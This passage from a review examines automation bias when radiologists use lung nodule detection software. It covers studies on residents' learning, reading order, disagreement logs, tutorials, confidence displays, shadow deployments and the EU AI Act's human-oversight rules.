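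Her argument is plausible, but the experiments so far have been too short to test it. In *Learning from the machine*, Chassagnon, Billet and colleagues (2023) asked eight radiology residents to interpret 500 chest X-rays for five abnormalities, including lung nodules. After 150 X-rays, they split the residents into two groups of similar ability and gave one group software for part of the remaining work. According to the summary in *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, sensitivity rose from 43% to 53% and specificity from 90% to 94% with the software. Performance returned to its starting level once the residents were working alone again.

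The software helped the residents without teaching them much. It did not make them worse either, but a few hundred X-rays are hardly enough to show how years of training with the software always available would affect them.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. When the residents could get AI help with a click, they asked for it in 70% of cases, more often for mild and moderate disease than for severe disease. They made smaller errors with it and generally did not follow it when it was badly wrong. The researchers did not test whether the residents later scored better or worse alone. Scoring visible disease is also a different task from searching for a nodule that may not be there.

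Software seems to teach more when a course uses it for teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment on breast ultrasound in which 12 residents, split into three tiny groups, studied alone, with software or with an expert. Average scores were 38 for those who studied alone, 52 for those who used software and 54 for those taught by an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that training with AI improved medical students' detection of hip fractures but made no significant difference to the reading of chest X-rays. The hip fracture students practised on 100 cases and the chest X-ray students on only 15, and a chest X-ray can show many more kinds of abnormality.

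A trainee who reads the scan first can at least compare her findings with the software's marks. If the software marks a nodule she missed, she learns where she went wrong. But she learns nothing about the nodules they both missed, and she might take the absence of marks as confirmation that there was nothing to find. A senior radiologist who reads the scan without looking at the marks could point out some of those nodules.

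The Beijing records show how the software can change what juniors learn from their seniors. Before the software arrived, seniors usually corrected juniors for missing a nodule, but by the second year they usually corrected them for reporting one they should have left out. The later corrections help juniors practice judging the software's marks, but are less useful for learning to search a lung. If juniors always draft their reports with the software on, their seniors also can't tell what they would have found alone.

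### From second reader to concurrent reader

A department can adopt the software as a second reader and later find that radiologists open the marks before finishing their own search. They have a strong incentive to do this, because second reading took 78 seconds longer per scan in the comparison cited earlier. For a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, that adds 65 minutes.

The Beijing studies hint at such a change. The 2025 paper says that radiologists should make the diagnosis first and the software should then check it, but adds that some may rely on its results to modify their own. In the 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues describe both junior and senior radiologists as consulting the output during diagnosis. The large time saving at Anzhen is also hard to reconcile with strict second reading, which adds a step, unless automatic measurement and typing saved more time than that step took.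 None of this proves that the radiologists changed the order over time, because they may always have consulted the output early.

The speed of the software can also determine whether radiologists start reading a scan before they see the AI's alert. In the clot study, alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so she had at least begun to look for herself. If an upgrade delivered alerts a few minutes sooner, they would be waiting when she opened the scan. A department that relied on slow processing to keep the first reading independent could lose that independence without anyone deciding to change the workflow.

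It is less clear whether time pressure makes radiologists more likely to follow the software. In the clot study, they rejected 18.5% of positive flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The time of day is only a rough guide to how hurried a radiologist is, and a rejection rate doesn't show when she looked at the flag. It would be better to log when each radiologist opened the marks and how much of the scan she had already viewed.

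The reading order may also affect how well radiologists perform when the software is unavailable. They get practice at searching alone on every scan in strict second reading, but not in concurrent reading. If the drop that Wu and colleagues found came from a change in search habits, it should be smaller among radiologists who had kept to second reading. Repeating the experiment in departments that use different reading orders would test this.

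## Ways to match reliance to the software's accuracy

A measure that reduces over-reliance on detection software may increase under-reliance, and vice versa. For example, a warning about automation bias might make a radiologist reject more false marks but also more correct ones. To find out whether a measure works, a department has to count errors of over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

### A log of disagreements

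A disagreement log lists every place where the radiologist's first reading and the software's output differ. The department records how the radiologist handled each one and later finds out which reading was right from a biopsy, a follow-up scan or a review by colleagues who can't see the software's output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends writing one line for every disagreement and argues that after a year the record will show where the tool fails in that department.

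When the radiologist and the software disagree, accepting the software's output means adding a finding if it marked a spot she did not report, or withdrawing a finding if it left hers unmarked. The log below contains 200 invented disagreements. The software in this example makes far fewer useless marks than the software in the earlier one.

| Invented log | Software right, accepted | Software right, dismissed | Software wrong, accepted | Software wrong, dismissed |
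|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software marked a spot she had not reported | 21 | 9 | 13 | 117 |
| Software left her finding unmarked | 6 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 22 | 138 |

Over-reliance is the share of the software's wrong outputs that she accepted. Under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that she dismissed.

over-reliance = 22 / (22 + 138) = 14%

under-reliance = 13 / (27 + 13) = 33%

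These totals don't show her most dangerous habit, which was withdrawing real nodules that the software had left unmarked. She withdrew nine of 30 such nodules (30%). She accepted only 13 of 130 false marks (10%), so a department that looked only at her response to marks would conclude that she was hard to mislead.

Her overall score would be even less informative. She was right in 165 of the 200 disagreements (82.5%). A radiologist who dismissed everything would have been right in 160 (80%), with no over-reliance and 100% under-reliance.

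At 15 seconds a line, writing 200 lines of the log takes 50 minutes. Finding out whether the radiologist or the software was right takes much longer, and the resulting error rates are still imprecise. With nine errors in 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, so a department would need years of records, or several radiologists' records combined, to estimate the rate for one kind of nodule with useful precision.

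The log also leaves out every nodule that both the radiologist and the software missed, because they did not disagree about those. If she starts to search less carefully because she expects the marks, she will overlook some nodules she used to find and then accept the software's marks for them, which the log will count as successes.

### Showing radiologists their own record

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected a real log of this kind and then tested whether feedback improved reliance. The experiment was on prostate MRI, not lung nodules. Eight radiologists each decided whether 75 patients had clinically significant prostate cancer, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Biopsies had already established the correct diagnoses.

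The radiologists and the AI initially disagreed in 181 of the 600 readings. The AI was right in 109 of these and wrong in 72. The radiologists kept their own answer in 80 of the 109 cases where the AI was right (73% under-reliance) and switched to the AI's answer in eight of the 72 where it was wrong (11% over-reliance). They ended up right in 93 of the 181 disagreements, compared with 109 if they had always switched.

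At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page of results from the first round. It listed how often they had disagreed with the AI, how often they had switched, and how many of those switches were right. It also compared the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the two together. The radiologists had to answer a question about the figures before continuing. They then read 100 cases, 50 of them from the first round, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

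| The 50 repeated cases | Accuracy | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% | 123 seconds |
| AI shown after a first reading | 65.7% | 145 seconds |
| AI shown first, after feedback | 64.7% | 116 seconds |
| AI alone | 70.0% | |

The feedback produced no detectable gain in accuracy. But Chen and colleagues introduced the feedback and changed the reading order at the same time, so one change could have raised accuracy while the other lowered it. The radiologists rated their trust in the AI at an average of 3 out of 5 after the first round and 2.5 after the second, even though the AI had been more accurate than they were on average.

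Overall accuracy figures may be the wrong kind of feedback, because even if they show that the AI is right more often than a radiologist, they don't show her which of her answers to change. Participants in this experiment said the AI was poor at finding cancers in the transition zone, an inner part of the prostate. They weren't given separate results for each zone, which might have been more useful. Nodule software could similarly have separate results for nodules near the hilum, beside vessels and in open lung.

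With nodules, the error may also be too much reliance on the software rather than too little. The prostate AI was right in most disagreements, so the radiologists lost accuracy by keeping their own answers. When software makes 40 false marks for every new nodule it finds, radiologists are right to dismiss most of its new marks.

### Saving the first reading before the marks appear

The image viewer could enforce second reading, which a label only specifies, by hiding the software's marks until the radiologist has saved her findings. This targets over-reliance, because she can't use the marks in place of her own search. If she later withdraws a finding, the saved version shows that she had seen it. A department could then require her to justify any deletion with a reason from the scan itself.

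Experiments have compared reading orders, but there is little evidence that requiring radiologists to read a chest CT before seeing the software's marks prevents errors. In Kunar's mammography experiment with untrained participants, showing the marks after a first reading helped only when the software had marked the wrong place. In the prostate experiment, accuracy was about the same in both orders.

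Recording an answer before seeing the AI's could also increase under-reliance, because people may be reluctant to reverse a decision they have just recorded. The prostate radiologists changed their answer in only 20% of disagreements. When they saw the AI's answer first, their final answer agreed with it slightly more often (78% of readings compared with 76%), though half of the cases in the second round were new.

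Pesapane calls reading the scan first the cheapest protection available against anchoring on the AI's answer. It needs no new technology, but it takes time. The extra step added about 21 seconds per case in the prostate experiment, and second reading of chest CT took 78 seconds longer than concurrent reading in the comparison that Rubin cites. A busy department could easily decide that it doesn't have time to do this on every scan.

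One way to save time is to interrupt the radiologist only when her report and the software's output differ. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes using language software to compare the dictated report with the findings on the image and raise an alert only when something seems to be missing from the report. This would keep the first reading independent and spare her from opening the output when the two agree. It would suit only software with few false marks, because at two per scan, most scans would trigger an alert.

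### A tutorial before the first scan

Ewals and colleagues tested a tutorial for nodule software in a simulated reading room. Seventeen specialists and three residents from seven Dutch medical centres went through the tutorial, which used three CT scans to show what the AI could do and where it went wrong, including false marks and missed nodules. Half only read the explanations, while the other half also answered four questions about the AI and received feedback on their answers.

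Each participant then assessed seven heart CT scans that had incidentally shown lung nodules. They first worked alone, recording the number of nodules, the probability of cancer and their advice on follow-up. After seeing the AI's output, they could revise all three.

The tutorials raised the radiologists' average score from 5.7 to 8.6 on an 11-question test of what the AI could and couldn't do. The version with questions was not significantly better than the version without. Scores did not change significantly after the radiologists had used the AI on the seven scans, which suggests that brief use teaches them less about the software's weaknesses than being told about them.

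The tutorial taught participants more about the AI but did not significantly change their trust in it, measured by their average agreement with 12 statements about its trustworthiness and competence. The version of the tutorial also had no significant effect on how often they revised their assessments.

| After seeing the AI's output (140 assessments) | Assessment changed | Main direction | Confidence changed | Confidence rose |
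|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 | 23 added nodules | 82 | 75 |
| Probability of cancer | 32 | 24 raised it | 50 | 42 |
| Follow-up advice | 12 | 8 advised earlier follow-up | 28 | 22 |

Confidence changed much more often than the assessments did, and it mostly rose. Some of the added confidence was justified, since assessments with correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100. Seven changes replaced wrong advice with correct advice, one did the reverse, and four replaced one wrong answer with another.

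These results don't show that the tutorial improved calibration. Every participant received a tutorial, so there was no comparison group without one. All seven patients had lung cancer, so extra caution was usually appropriate. The AI had made false marks on four of the seven scans, but the researchers did not check whether the nodules radiologists added were real. With only five participants for each combination of tutorial and display, the study could have detected only large differences.

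A tutorial is still attractive because it takes time only once and can address both kinds of error. Examples of nodules the software missed give radiologists a reason to keep findings it didn't mark, and examples of difficult nodules it caught give them a reason to examine its marks. The participants also wanted to know which data the developers had used to train and test the AI, and how they had decided what counted as a correct answer. The department would have to repeat at least part of the tutorial after a major update.

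### Explanations that lower trust or make errors convincing

Ewals and colleagues also tested whether explaining the AI's cancer predictions affected trust. Half of the participants saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location beside the prediction, and the other half saw the prediction without these details.

Trust fell significantly over the seven scans among radiologists who saw the explanations, but not among the others. Some radiologists had noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with similar listed features. The researchers had expected explanations to raise trust, but they accept that the fall may have been appropriate if the AI was inconsistent. The explanations did not significantly change how often radiologists revised their assessments.

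Two expert radiologists, not the AI, had written the listed features. The participants didn't know this, so they were judging the AI's consistency by features it may not have used. Real software can mislead people in the same way if it explains a prediction after making it and the explanation doesn't match how it made the prediction.

Explanations can also fail to protect clinicians from wrong output. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not remove the harm. The review reports that heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output, are unstable and often locate disease poorly. It warns that an unclear explanation may erode trust, while an overly persuasive one may increase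 automation bias.

Pesapane makes a similar point about heat maps, which show where the AI responded but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He suggests treating them as a prompt to look again, but a nodule mark already prompts the radiologist to do so. If the software has marked a vessel, colouring it red adds no evidence that it is a nodule, and the radiologist can check by scrolling through the slices. Explanations also take time to read, and staff in Brisbane were already complaining about clutter.

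### Showing how certain the software is

A confidence display is meant to help the radiologist rely on the software more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. It could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, provided the stated confidence is accurate and the radiologist understands it.

A radiologist could easily misunderstand the AI's confidence display in the Dutch study. The AI labelled each nodule benign or malignant and gave its confidence as low, medium or high, with a small bar graph and a percentage. For a malignant label, low confidence meant a 25% chance that the label was right, medium meant 30% and high meant 38%, so even a high-confidence malignant label was more likely to be wrong than right. For a benign label, the chances were 94%, 97% and over 99%.

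The radiologists said the percentages were hard to interpret, and Ewals and colleagues suggest that bar graphs alone might work better. But without the percentages, a radiologist who saw a full bar beside the word "malignant" could not tell that it meant 38%. Another problem is that the researchers calculated the percentages for whole patients but applied them to individual nodules.

A newer approach is to show radiologists when to disregard the AI. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammography study presented at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting. The software sorted each case into one of three zones. Its positive results were reliable in the "rule-in" zone and its negative results in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, it advised radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

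Mean sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones, although the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. The negative predictive value, the share of cases called clear that were clear, was 66.4%, 71.1% and 94.6% respectively. Specificity, positive predictive value and overall ability to separate cancers from other cases showed no statistically significant differences.

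The gain in sensitivity is very large but needs confirmation. A third of the cases that unaided readers called clear contained cancer, so cancers must have been far more common than in ordinary screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that the approach needs testing in larger reader studies and more varied screening populations. Hall doesn't report reading times.

Sorting whole scans into three zones could help radiologists when the software misses a nodule. A score on each mark can't, because a missed nodule has no mark. A label for the whole scan could show that the absence of marks is unreliable, perhaps because the patient moved or the slices were thick. But if the software is confident and wrong, and puts a scan with a missed nodule into the rule-out zone, the radiologist has more reason to stop looking than she would without the label.

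### Hidden trials, planted cases and days without software

Departments can also run their own checks. The measures below are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from general guidance or the problems described in earlier sections, not from trials showing that they improve radiologists' reliance on nodule software.

In a hidden trial, often called a shadow deployment, the software runs on the department's scans while the radiologists who report them can't see its output. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* recommends starting this way, then running a small pilot before full use. The trial shows how many false marks the software makes on local scans and how many nodules it finds that local radiologists missed. The department can also fix technical faults before they damage trust, as such faults seem to have done in Brisbane.

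A hidden trial doesn't slow down the reporting radiologists, but somebody has to check the marks. Dismissing the false marks on 1,000 scans takes more than five hours, assuming two per scan and ten seconds each. A second person should review the hidden output within days rather than at the end of the trial, because the software may have marked a cancer that a radiologist missed, and the patient would need to know soon.

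Planted cases are meant to catch errors that don't appear in a disagreement log. The department adds old scans with known nodules to a radiologist's worklist, including some nodules that the software actually missed. She knows she will receive test cases but not which ones they are, and her reports on them never enter a patient's record. To measure the software's effect, the department also needs to know how often she or similar colleagues find the same nodules without it.

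The test needs enough planted cases to distinguish a less thorough search from bad luck. Suppose a radiologist normally finds 60% of these nodules unaided. If she searched just as well with the software, she would have less than a 1% chance of finding six or fewer out of 20, so that result would be a serious warning. With only five cases, she would find one or none about 9% of the time by chance. Twenty cases at 210 seconds each would take 70 minutes. Knowing that some cases are tests may make her more careful than usual, which would be good for patients but would make the test understate the problem.

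Regularly reading scans without the software is meant to preserve the habit of searching the whole lung. It makes the most sense in departments that use concurrent reading, and it could reveal a fall in detection like the one Wu and colleagues found.

Reading without the software saves time, but the radiologist will miss some nodules it would have marked. In the earlier example, the second reading added nine nodules over 240 scans, so a radiologist who read 50 scans without it would report about two fewer. The department could avoid this by having a colleague check the software's marks later that day, but the radiologist might then search a little less carefully, knowing that a check was coming.

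An outage plan covers unplanned software failures. The most important part is making sure that radiologists notice the failure. If the software fails and the screen shows no marks, a radiologist may think it has examined the scan and found nothing. The viewer should therefore distinguish between a scan with no marks and a scan that the software has not processed.

The plan should also state which reports can go out without the software and which should wait. At Urbanside, a chest radiologist kept returning to one scan because the marks had not loaded. The decision to release a report should not depend on how anxious the radiologist feels. Once the software is running again, the department can use it to process the scans from the outage and check any new marks. This may delay some final reports, but it would catch nodules that radiologists missed while adjusting to reading alone.

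### What the rules and professional bodies ask for

The current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires makers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them stay aware of what it calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and disregard it when they choose.

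This provision does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date by a year, to 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI covered by EU product laws. This includes AI in medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. The delay was partly because the technical standards that makers could use to show compliance were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's page *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

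The Act will apply to a system already on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private clinic could therefore keep using a nodule program bought in 2027, without the protections of Article 14, as long as the maker does not change its design significantly.

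Hospitals have duties under the Act too. An earlier version of the text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are also due to apply to medical devices from August 2028. More generally, organisations must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the 2026 amendment removed the stricter requirement to ensure a sufficient level of it.

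Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on makers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Their objection fits the evidence from radiology. A maker can warn radiologists about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read in a day and whether they have time for a first reading. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that a warning exists but not whether a radiologist was thinking of it when she deleted a finding.

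Professional guidance concentrates on monitoring the software after a hospital starts using it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises the European Society of Radiology's consensus recommendations, published as *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025). According to that summary, the maker is legally responsible for surveillance, but radiologists should help by overseeing the output, reporting incidents and giving structured feedback. The society's earlier advice, *Guiding AI in radiology*, calls for systems that can track how hospitals use AI and whether it harms patients.

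The American College of Radiology's recognition programme, ARCH-AI, includes guidelines for adopting AI safely, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*.

Monitoring in practice seems to fall well short of the advice. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, with hospitals relying on informal user comments, occasional audits and reports of harm. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the Mayo Clinic's efforts to monitor the 17 radiology algorithms it has developed and put into use, and note that few hospitals have published practical experience of such monitoring.

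A department that monitors only its software's accuracy can miss changes in how radiologists use it. Suppose a nodule program's sensitivity stays at 85% for three years while radiologists gradually start withdrawing findings that it hasn't marked. To detect this change, the department would have to keep each radiologist's first reading and compare it with the final report.
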